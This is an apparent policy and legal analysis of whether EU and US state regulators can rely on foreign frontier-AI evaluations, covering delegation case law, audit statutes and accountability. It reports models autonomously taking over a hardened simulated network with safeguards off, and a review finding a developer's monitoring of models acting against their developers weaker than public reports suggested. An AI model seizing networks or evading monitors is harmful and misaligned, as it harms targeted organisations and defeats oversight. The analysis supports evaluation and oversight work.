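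The EU has more discretion to lose today. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to run its own evaluations through the AI Office and ask developers for corrective measures, so it can contest a developer's judgement of what is acceptable. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the EU places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate. They also found that almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings, so there are currently few foreign verdicts for the EU to accept. The objection is mainly about what a recognition agreement might commit a regulator to later.

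### Accepting the result and keeping the verdict

The main reply is that a regulator can use a foreign measurement and ignore the foreign verdict. In the invented example, both regulators accept the 2 percent figure, but each applies its own threshold. Thurnherr and colleagues propose much the same division between UK AISI and the AI Office.

Chemical regulators have worked this way for more than 40 years. In 1981 the council of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in several countries has to show how the substance affects animals, soil and water. Without the decision, it might have to repeat the same animal study for each government.

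1. The participating countries agree on test methods, which the OECD publishes as Test Guidelines. A guideline for a feeding study covers such things as the number of animals, the doses and the length of exposure.
2. The laboratory follows the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. It writes a study plan in advance, makes one person responsible for the study, has separate quality-assurance staff check the work, and keeps the raw data and specimens.
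3. A monitoring authority in the laboratory's own country inspects it and audits some of its studies.
4. Inspectors from other participating countries periodically evaluate that monitoring authority.
5. The company submits the study to a regulator abroad. If the study followed the guideline and the laboratory practice rules, the regulator has to accept the data for its assessment and may not demand a repeat simply because the work took place in another country.
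6. The regulator makes its own assessment and decides what to do about the chemical.

In the last step, a regulator still decides which studies to require, how to interpret them, how much of the substance its own population will be exposed to, how large a safety margin to leave, and whether to approve, restrict or ban the product. If it has good reason to doubt a study, it can ask the other country's monitoring authority for information about it.

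Regulators use this freedom. The EU does not allow farmers to use the weedkiller atrazine because it could contaminate groundwater above 0.1 micrograms per litre, the European limit for any single pesticide. The US Environmental Protection Agency allows atrazine on farms and sets its limit in drinking water at 3 micrograms per litre, 30 times the European limit. The United States and all EU countries take part in the Mutual Acceptance of Data, which has never obliged either side to adopt the other's limit.

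The OECD has estimated that the system saves governments and companies more than €300 million a year. It also includes countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, which suggests that sharing data does not require values as similar as sharing thresholds would.

Frontier AI has only fragments of such a system. The international network's guidance on method, from July 2026, is an early attempt at the first step. The third and fourth steps, in which governments inspect the laboratories and then check one another's inspectors, appear to have no counterpart. A developer can also change a model or its safeguards between the test and the release, whereas a chemical stays the same between the laboratory and the field. Governments could close some of these practical gaps. The deeper problem with the reply is its assumption that testers can measure first and leave every value judgement to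 the regulator.

### Value judgements inside the measurement

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a claim that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. Most people would want far better evidence about the drug. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

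Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. Chemical regulators have built essentially this reply into their institutions. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's answer. He would say that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 percent has already accepted the claim that the evidence supports 2 percent, and had to decide when the evidence for that claim was good enough.

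Rudner's answer alone seems a little hasty, since a scientist can also report how uncertain the 2 percent is. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) is harder to dismiss because it locates the judgements in the data themselves. Douglas discusses a 1978 study in which rats were fed dioxin and pathologists counted the tumours on slides of their livers. Reviews of the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990 produced different counts. Some of the tissue was borderline. Calling it cancerous makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while calling it benign makes them more likely to permit a harmful one. The pathologist therefore weighs these two errors before a regulator sees the total.

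AI testers face the same choice when a model refuses a task, because the model could be unable to help or merely unwilling. Martino Lena reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, and calls this "a choice about which error to prefer". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70 percent if refusals count as successes, 40 percent if they count as failures, and 57 percent (40 out of 70) if the tester leaves them out.

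Choosing when to stop testing is another judgement of this kind. If a model fails ten attempts out of ten, the usual 95 percent interval for its true success rate still extends to about 31 percent. After 100 failures in a row, it extends to about 4 percent. A tester who stops at ten saves money but is more likely to miss a dangerous ability. The AI Security Institute's optstop tool continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Software can apply such a rule consistently, but someone still has to decide how precise or stable the estimates must be, and a regulator worried about a biological attack might choose differently from one worried about spam.

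So a foreign measurement can reflect the foreign tester's priorities even if the regulator rejects the tester's verdict. This is a more serious problem when the regulator can't undo the tester's choices. Other pathologists could re-read the dioxin slides because the slides still existed. Likewise, a regulator that receives separate counts of completed, failed and refused tasks can calculate whichever score it prefers. But if the tester stopped after ten attempts, the regulator can't tell from the data what an eleventh would have shown.

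### The December 2026 cyber-range report

UK AISI's latest hacking tests illustrate how much a foreign regulator can learn from a well-documented result. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which the institute spent five months designing, building and securing. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

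GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95 percent interval for the true success rate is about 74 to 100 percent, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, with its cyber safeguards switched off. The result of 12 out of 12 therefore describes what the model can do without those safeguards. An official who saw only the score might wrongly conclude that anyone can now use the public version to break into a well-defended European company. The result does not show how well the safeguards work, which is the more urgent question for a regulator deciding whether the version on sale is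 acceptable.

Other conditions made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error initially gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further caveats from the technical report. The testers had turned off one standard Windows protection because it worked badly inside the simulation, the software lacked the latest security updates, and the models had a single narrow goal. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that a small network has fewer ways in but is also easier to get around.

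The institute described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model might have improved them. This caveat matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A regulator that accepted Sol's failures as proof of safety would also be accepting the testers' judgment of how much effort was enough.

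The running times show how much can depend on that view. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. If the institute had ended every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least 6 of the 11 runs it completed, assuming it worked no faster under the limit. The same model's success rate would have fallen from 100 percent to below 50 percent. A tester concerned about impatient criminals might reasonably choose a 24-hour limit, while one concerned about a hostile state would allow weeks.

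The report would also be more useful to regulators in California than to those in the EU. The models worked without human help, which is close to the kind of cyberattack that California's definition covers. The EU Code also requires developers to consider how much a model could help a human attacker, which the institute did not measure. California's officials would still have to judge whether such an attack could plausibly cause $1 billion of damage, and the takeover of one small simulated company does not settle that.

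### Which parts of a result can travel

Regulators in any country can rely on the finding that, under the stated conditions, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network 12 times. They can also rely on the comparison with the older models, since all three faced the same network. These successes are real even if the British testers' priorities explain why they ran this test.

Other governments can use scores and cut-offs if they also receive the test records. From complete logs of a 100-hour run, a European analyst can work out what a 24-hour limit would have shown, but can't work out the result of a 100-hour run from logs that stop at 24 hours. Testers who expect other governments to use their work should therefore run tests for longer than their own government needs, keep the different outcomes separate, and report how the success rate changes with time and money. Martino Lena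 has similarly proposed that developers publish a list of the points where they make value judgements, so that outsiders can see and contest each choice. Such a list would also be useful for government laboratories.

A model's failure on a test is harder for another country's regulator to rely on, because it depends on how hard the testers tried, so the regulator may need further runs. These may cost little compared with building the test network, which took five months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run, so a dozen runs would cost roughly $2,000. If UK AISI lent other governments the network as well as the results, each could choose its own time limit or add defenders. They would still need the developer's permission to test with the safeguards off.

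The regulator has to test the version on sale, with its safeguards on, unless the foreign laboratory has already done so. It also has to examine any threat that its own law covers but the foreign test left out. For the EU, these threats would include manipulation and help to human hackers.

Even a perfect test would not supply the probability p that a regulator compares with the threshold p* = C/L. Suppose the laboratory finds that a model succeeds in half of its attacks, and domestic intelligence officers put the chance of a serious attempt at 4 percent. Multiplying these invented figures gives the 2 percent in the earlier example. A country with fewer enemies might put the chance of an attempt at 1 percent, which would give 0.5 percent, and even the stricter regulator's rule would then allow the model. The 50 percent success rate can come from London, but the regulator has to estimate the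 chance of an attack on its own territory, and its political system has to decide how much loss and delay the public should accept.

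## Whether EU and US state law allow reliance on a foreign test

A regulator that finds a British test sound still needs legal authority to rely on it. Courts in Europe and the United States generally let officials use an outsider's report as evidence, provided the officials examine it and make the decision themselves. Courts are much more suspicious when the outsider makes the decision. If the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, reads the results of UK AISI's hacking tests and then asks a developer for more safeguards, the Commission has made the decision. But if a rule obliged the AI Office to accept every model that UK AISI had passed, the British government would be exercising a power that EU lawmakers gave to the Commission.

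No court appears to have ruled on a foreign evaluation of a frontier model, so the law has to be inferred from older cases in other fields.

### How far the EU can hand over decisions

The basic EU rule on delegation comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, charged steelmakers a levy to even out the price of scrap iron, and left much of the work to two private-law bodies. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment, and the Court of Justice annulled it. The Court held that an institution could delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if judges could review their use strictly against objective criteria. It could not delegate a wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own, which would be an "actual transfer of responsibility".

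In 2014 the Court applied this rule more generously. EU lawmakers had given ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, the power to ban short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. The Court rejected the argument of the United Kingdom, then a member state, that this left ESMA too much discretion. ESMA could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability that had cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board and review any ban at least every three months. ESMA still had to judge what counted as a threat, but the Court found the power precise enough for judges to review.

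The ESMA judgment partly supports the case for recognition, because it accepts that a technical body may exercise some discretion. But the Court also relied on ESMA being an EU body whose decisions companies can challenge in the EU courts. A developer that disliked a UK AISI verdict could not sue the institute in those courts, nor could a European citizen who thought the verdict too lenient.

The Court came closer to addressing foreign bodies in Opinion 1/76 (1977), on a planned fund, shared with Switzerland, that would pay barge owners to take surplus vessels out of service temporarily. The Court did not decide whether the Community could, in general, delegate powers to such a body, because the draft rules defined the fund's powers so precisely that they were only executive. It did object to other parts of the plan.

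An agreement could therefore probably let a British laboratory run a specified hacking test and count the successes. An agreement that let the British government decide that a 2 percent risk of disaster is acceptable to Europeans would be much harder to defend. Choices such as how to count refusals and when to stop testing fall between these two cases, and an agreement that fixed them in advance would be safer under *Meroni* than one that left them to the tester.

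The AI Office could not sign a binding agreement of this kind alone. In 1991 the Commission concluded an agreement with the United States to cooperate in competition cases. France sued, and in 1994 the Court held that the Commission had no power to conclude it, because the treaties gave that power to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the same limit applies to it.

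The Commission can still use a British report as evidence, but it has to examine the report properly. In a 1991 case brought by the Technical University of Munich, the Commission had refused duty-free import of a Japanese electron microscope after consulting a group of experts. The Court found the decision invalid, partly because nothing showed that the group had the technical knowledge to judge the instrument. An AI Office that relied on a foreign laboratory would likewise want a record of why it thought the testers were competent.

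The Commission can also disagree with its experts. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed that EU institutions had imposed although their own scientific committee saw no immediate danger. The court said that institutions that reject an expert opinion must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard, but that the decision remains theirs because "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." This reasoning applies with more force to scientists who work for another government, since those in *Pfizer* worked for the EU.

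### What Article 39 covers

The AI Act contains one explicit route for foreign testers. Under Article 39, a conformity assessment body established in a non-EU country may do the work of a "notified body", one of the independent organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The EU must have an agreement with the country concerned, and the body must meet the Act's own requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should actively pursue such agreements.

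Article 39 lets a foreign body apply European rules. A laboratory in Seoul that qualified would check a medical device containing AI against the AI Act, so the EU would keep control of the standard and hand over only the inspection. This is consistent with *Meroni*, and it shows that EU lawmakers do not object to testers merely because they are foreign. British laboratories would need a new agreement first, because the post-Brexit trade deal between the EU and the United Kingdom has no general arrangement for accepting each other's conformity assessments.

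Nothing comparable covers general-purpose models. Their developers do not need a certificate from a notified body, so there is no certification role for a foreign body to fill. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The developer can use outside testers, and the Act has no rule on where they must be based. A developer could therefore include a UK AISI report in the evidence it gives the AI Office. The Commission would still decide whether the developer had met its duties, and could test the model itself under Article 92.

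Because there is no recognition clause, the AI Office can use any good evidence it finds without waiting for a treaty. But a developer has no right to insist that a foreign test count, and the AI Office can ask for the same work again even if the first test was excellent.

### What US courts have told federal agencies

American courts distinguish between advice and decisions in much the same way. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the Federal Communications Commission had to determine where new telephone companies needed the established companies' equipment to compete, and it let state commissions make part of that determination, market by market. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the arrangement. It held that an agency may usually delegate decisions to its own staff, but needs evidence that Congress authorised it to delegate them to outsiders, whether private bodies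 or other governments. The judges worried that the public would no longer know whom to hold responsible, and that outsiders might pursue their own goals.

The same judgment let agencies ask outsiders for facts and advice, as long as they did not rubber-stamp the answer. A British count of successful break-ins would be a fact of this kind, but adopting a British pass without further thought would look more like the telephone case.

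The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its parties jointly approve exemptions for critical uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group complained that the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed more new production of the pesticide than the parties' decisions permitted. The court held that those decisions were political commitments that American judges could not enforce. It saw serious constitutional problems with treating them as law, because Congress would then have handed lawmaking power to an international body. So even if the United States joined a treaty whose members jointly approved AI models, it could not assume that each approval would become American law.

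These rulings bind federal agencies. CAISI would have to follow them if Congress made it a regulator, but a state agency is bound by its own state's constitution and courts.

### State limits on following another government's rules

State constitutions have their own rules against giving away legislative power. Courts have long distinguished between copying another jurisdiction's existing rules and promising to follow whatever it enacts later. In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), California's Supreme Court said that copying existing rules was perfectly valid, but that attempting to adopt another jurisdiction's future regulations was generally held to be an unconstitutional delegation.

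California could write the test conditions that UK AISI used in November 2026 into a statute. But a statute requiring developers to pass "the UK AISI test, as amended from time to time" would conflict with *Brock*, because British officials could then change the legal duties of companies in San Francisco.

The same court was more permissive in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968). Voters in the city of Alhambra had proposed a rule that its firefighters should earn at least the average paid to firefighters in the city and the county of Los Angeles. Whenever Los Angeles raised wages, Alhambra would have to follow. The court allowed this because Alhambra would have made the basic policy choice itself, by deciding that its pay should keep up with its neighbours'. Alhambra also had some protection from abuse, since Los Angeles had to pay the same wages to its own staff and so had no reason to set them too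 high.

A state that wanted to follow British test methods could use this reasoning. British hospitals and ministries are exposed to the same models as Californian ones, so the British government has its own reasons to test them well. The protection is weaker than Alhambra's. Los Angeles could not overpay without spending its own money, but the British government could make a test easier to keep American developers cooperative, and Californians would share the risk.

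By contrast, the constitutions of New York and Illinois expressly let lawmakers define taxable income by reference to federal law as it changes, which suggests that the drafters did not want to leave it to the courts to decide whether even this convenient arrangement was allowed. Neither clause mentions safety tests or foreign governments. A state lawyer would probably advise naming a dated version of any foreign method, or having a state agency approve each update.

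### Agreements with foreign governments

A state needs no agreement with the UK to accept British reports on its own initiative. If it promises something in return, it has to consider the US Constitution's Compact Clause, which forbids a state to enter into "any Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power without the consent of Congress. Since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court has read the clause to require consent for agreements between states only if they tend to increase the states' power at the expense of federal supremacy. The Court has not clearly decided whether the same test applies to agreements with foreign governments.

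The nearest example is California's carbon market. California and Quebec each issue permits to emit greenhouse gases, and their agreement lets a company in California comply with a Quebec permit. The Trump administration sued in 2019. In 2020 a federal district court rejected its arguments that the agreement was a forbidden treaty or compact, noting that California remained free to change its programme. The court later rejected the argument that the agreement interfered with US foreign policy. A state that accepted British test reports on similar terms would have a reasonable case, although one district court's ruling does not bind the others.

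Federal foreign policy can override a state law with or without an international agreement. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business in Burma, because it interfered with the flexible powers over sanctions that Congress had given the president. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), it struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, because the law conflicted with the president's policy, set out in agreements with Germany and others, of settling Holocaust-era claims through voluntary cooperation.

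These cases would matter if a state ordered developers to have their models tested in London while the federal government was asking them not to, as it did in September 2026. The federal government could argue that the order undermined its policy, as California's disclosure rule had in *Garamendi*. The state could answer that the White House had made only an informal request to companies, which is much weaker than an agreement with a foreign government. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court also refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas law. But a state official who merely reads a published UK AISI report would be legally safe whichever argument prevailed.

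Congress could make the question of state law moot by overriding state AI laws altogether, and the Trump administration has pressed for that. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework that would displace many of them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and as of early December 2026 no federal law appears to have displaced the frontier laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois passed its Act despite the administration's strong opposition.

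### Audits under the Illinois Act

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, comes closest to giving a foreign test legal effect because it requires outside audits. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's duties on safety frameworks and disclosure. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who know frontier-model safety.

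The Act does not require the auditor to be American or to work in Illinois. It also does not define "third party", and CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* calls the choice of auditor the question the statute leaves unanswered. A qualified firm in London could apparently do the audit. The developer could require the firm's staff to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises without taking copies, since the Act allows such precautions for reasons that include US national security. An order like the one in June 2026, which cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, could make the audit harder still.

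It is less clear whether a foreign government body could be the auditor. The Act defines a "person" as a nongovernmental individual or organisation, but it calls the auditor a "third party", so the definition does not settle the matter. The larger obstacle is that an Illinois auditor has to find out whether the developer followed its published framework, whether it put senior staff in charge of doing so, and whether its internal controls work. A capability test does not show any of these things. UK AISI's report on the Zero Energy network, for example, describes what two OpenAI models could do to a simulated company.

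A foreign test can still be relevant. If a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders test for hacking ability, a UK AISI report helps the auditor check that the developer kept its promise. The developer also has to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, and a UK AISI test would presumably count as third-party involvement.

Illinois lets some outside rules replace its own, but only federal ones, so meeting the EU's requirements would not be enough. A state agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that match the Act on incident reporting, risk assessment and independent audits, and developers can then comply by following those. Illinois keeps the power to enforce, because a developer that chooses the federal route and breaks the federal standard also violates the Illinois Act. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*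 points out that the state's attorney general might therefore enforce federal rules that the federal government declines to enforce.

### California's auditor laws

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires a state agency to develop, by 2028, a way of designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. The law lists individuals, partnerships, academic institutions, nonprofits and corporations as possible auditors, and does not restrict where they are based. A British university could apply, but UK AISI does not fit the list easily because it is part of a government.

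SB 813 also requires the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable by accepting reports that auditors prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere, provided the reports also satisfy California's requirements. The law does not specify whose requirements the earlier report had to meet, so the agency could perhaps accept an audit prepared for European requirements.

From 2029, AB 1405, the companion law, forbids anyone to conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. Registered auditors must be independent, explain the limits of each audit and keep their evidence for at least ten years. Foreign companies can apparently register on the same terms as American ones. UK AISI's hacking tests do not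 assess compliance with California law, so the institute would not need to register to run them.

| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | Not under these laws |
| Could a private auditor based abroad do it? | Apparently, if competent and independent | Apparently, but from 2029 it must register to audit compliance with state law |
| Could a foreign government body do it? | Unclear | Probably not, since the definitions do not mention governments |
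| Would a foreign capability test be enough? | No | No, although it could inform an audit |

California's legislature reduced the legal weight of outside checks as it revised SB 813. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) began with certification of AI models by private organisations. An early version would have let a developer use certification as a defence to lawsuits over injury or property damage. Under a later version, certification only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The law as enacted treats an audit by a state-approved auditor as evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

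### The Illinois bill that relied on EU rules

One American bill, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have gone further. It proposed to shield developers from liability for disasters they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer normally had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report that met the bill's requirements. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the article on codes of practice.

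This would have given European rules legal effect in Illinois, although it did not mention European test results. The developer could instead have entered an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, but the shield would not have depended on how the models performed.

The bill did not say whether "requirements adopted under Article 56" included future versions. If it did, officials and experts in Europe could have changed the conditions for avoiding liability in Illinois, the sort of open-ended promise that *Brock* warns about. The developer's consent reduces the problem, because no company had to choose the European route, but it does little for people injured in a disaster. They would have lost a claim under conditions set partly in Brussels and had no say in the choice.

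The bill went to a Senate committee on 18 February, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). OpenAI backed it, but experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass because it was too weak on corporate liability. The Act that Illinois adopted that summer has no European option. The criticism Fortune reported was about liability, so the bill's difficulties do not show a rejection of foreign rules.

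### The democratic cost of rules that others can change

Michael Dorf, an American constitutional scholar, examined the worry behind *Brock*, which goes beyond legal form, in *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2008). Incorporation is dynamic when one jurisdiction adopts another's law and later changes to that law take effect automatically. Dorf uses "foreign" broadly, so a US state that follows federal tax definitions as they change is an example.

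Dorf accepts that the practice saves lawmakers work, can give them better rules than they would have written, and helps jurisdictions that want to act together. The drawback is that people who never elected the foreign lawmakers have to live under their later decisions. But a legislature that chose this arrangement, and can end it whenever it likes, is still governing itself. Dorf therefore argues that the democratic loss grows with the formal and practical barriers to revocation, as delegation comes closer to giving up sovereignty.

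This is a good answer to the claim that any reliance on foreign rules is undemocratic. It also explains why copying a fixed text is not always better. For example, UK AISI's hacking test from April 2026 was outdated by November, when the leading models were reliably taking over a much harder network. If a state had written the April test into law, its legislature's approval of the wording would hardly have helped its voters.

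However, revocation is harder in practice than it sounds. Suppose California automatically follows a British test and British officials relax it. Before the arrangement, Californians who wanted the stricter test only had to stop a bill that weakened it. Now they have to get a new bill through both houses and past the governor. A majority can still do this in principle, but the relaxed test applies until it does. Opponents may also not hear about a technical change made in London until a model has been on sale for months.

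Under EU law, the form of acceptance that gives away the most control would probably also be the slowest to undo. The AI Office can stop relying on a British report at any time if it uses the report only as evidence. To make British results binding, the EU would probably need a formal international agreement, and leaving one usually requires notice and a decision by the Council.

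## The objection that foreign test methods escape domestic scrutiny

A regulator's freedom to stop relying on a foreign test protects the public only if someone in the regulator's country can tell when the test has become unreliable. That requires some knowledge of the testers' methods, which testers of frontier models keep partly secret. If parliament asked why a dangerous model went on sale, the regulator might not know.

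A California senator has come close to raising this objection, in a complaint about secret testing by the US federal government.

### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is therefore not enough, because a forum might never examine it. The actor must also feel obliged to give the account and must not be free to choose what to tell.

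UK AISI is accountable to British institutions. It belongs to a government department, so a House of Commons committee can question its minister and officials, the National Audit Office can examine its work, and ministers can change its budget or leaders.

Suppose the AI Office takes no action on a model because UK AISI found it poor at hacking, and criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital in Lyon. A committee of the European Parliament summons the responsible commissioner, who can explain why the AI Office trusted UK AISI. But if the AI Office never received the details of the test, the commissioner cannot say how many attempts the testers allowed or whether the simulated network resembled a French hospital's. The committee can invite the testers to Brussels but cannot compel them to come, and the European Court of Auditors has no right to inspect files in London. A California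 legislative committee would have the same difficulty, since its subpoenas do not reach British officials.

The committee could still publish a harsh judgement. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence and accepts that someone other than the forum may impose the penalty, so the AI Office could respond by dropping the institute's results. But accountability fails earlier, because the institute has no obligation to explain itself to the committee, which has little to judge without an explanation. British MPs could ask for one, but they may not think to ask about Lyon.

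A defender of recognition could reply that the AI Office remains accountable for choosing the tester. Ministers regularly answer for outside experts whose work they could not do themselves. This reply is fair if the AI Office knows enough to justify its trust. Whether it does depends on what the testers keep secret and from whom.

### Why testers withhold their methods

Published test questions can end up in models' training data. Suppose a tester has 200 requests for dangerous help and a model complies with 80 of them, or 40 percent. If 50 typical requests leak and the model learns to refuse only those, it will still comply with 40 percent of the other 150, or 60. Its measured compliance rate falls to 30 percent, although it is no safer against any other request.

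Some test material is dangerous in itself. A guide for marking a model's advice on making a pathogen, for example, would also help a terrorist. Governments keep secret what their intelligence agencies have learned about attackers. Developers give testers access to unreleased models and details of their safeguards on condition that the testers keep them confidential. In August 2026, Anthropic left specific weaknesses of its internal monitoring out of a public risk report, partly to keep them out of training data.

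These reasons justify hiding test questions, marking guides and weak spots. They are much less convincing for the number of attempts, the time limit or the rule for counting refusals, because knowing these rarely helps an attacker. Those choices also reflect many of the tester's value judgements, so a foreign regulator has good reason to ask for them even when the questions stay secret.

### What American and British testers disclose

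Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several US agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies are to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

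The order does not provide for sharing assessments with allies, Congress or auditors. Allied intelligence services may still receive some results through their usual channels, but a civilian regulator such as the AI Office has no stated right to any.

Americans have also struggled to learn the rules of the voluntary review framework that the order created. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested records in August and sued in September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that Congress, the public and outside experts have no oversight of the process. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages including the seven-page framework. It cited national security, business confidentiality and the privacy of presidential and legal advice, among other grounds, according to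 Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). A European regulator would have even less chance of getting the records, because US freedom-of-information law bars intelligence agencies, including the NSA, from releasing records requested by foreign governments.

The civilian centre, CAISI, has become less open too. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked that CAISI be allowed to publish where possible. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

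However, the publication list of NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, includes assessments of Chinese models from the summer of 2026 and newer guidance on testing practice, but no recent assessment of an American model, which is what a European regulator would most want. The centre has also been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks guarding "against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A member of the European Parliament could reasonably want to question a tester with that task before Brussels relied on its work.

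The California complaint arose from this secrecy. In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, a sworn statement made on 30 August, Becker (2026) supported the Protect Democracy lawsuit while the legislature was considering SB 813, the bill on expert auditors. He wrote, "The Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see." Legislators had to decide whether the state's scheme should incorporate, complement or depart from a federal framework that none of them could read.

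Becker was one senator speaking about his own country's government. His argument seems to apply more strongly to a foreign government, because Californians can at least press their members of Congress to obtain the federal papers.

UK AISI is much more open. Its technical report on the Zero Energy network included the caveats readers needed to interpret the scores. It also published a full technical report on the summer's testing accident. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its own security team had noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. This is the kind of explanation Bovens has in mind, but no European or Californian forum could have demanded it.

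The institute also publishes selectively. It has issued individual reports on only some of the models it has tested, and in May 2024 it described five models under colour names, so readers could not tell which companies had made them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) records that the institute began testing in November 2023 but published its first public analysis of trends two years later. Anyone in the world can request its records under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, but the act's exemptions for national security and for information companies supply in confidence cover much of what a foreign legislator would ask about.

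### What readers of a public summary can miss

In October 2026, METR, a US organisation that evaluates frontier models, showed how a public summary can mislead even careful readers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's internal account of the risk that its models would act against their developers' intentions. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

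A regulator with only the public version could therefore have reached the same overall verdict while overestimating one of the safeguards. The mistake would have done little harm in July, but it would matter more with a later model capable enough that public safety depended on the monitoring.

This is one case, and it concerns a company's account of itself, whereas a government tester has less commercial reason to flatter a model. METR's review was also fairly light and relied only on the internal report. Still, METR found the difference just by reading the full document, and an outside regulator could not have found it.

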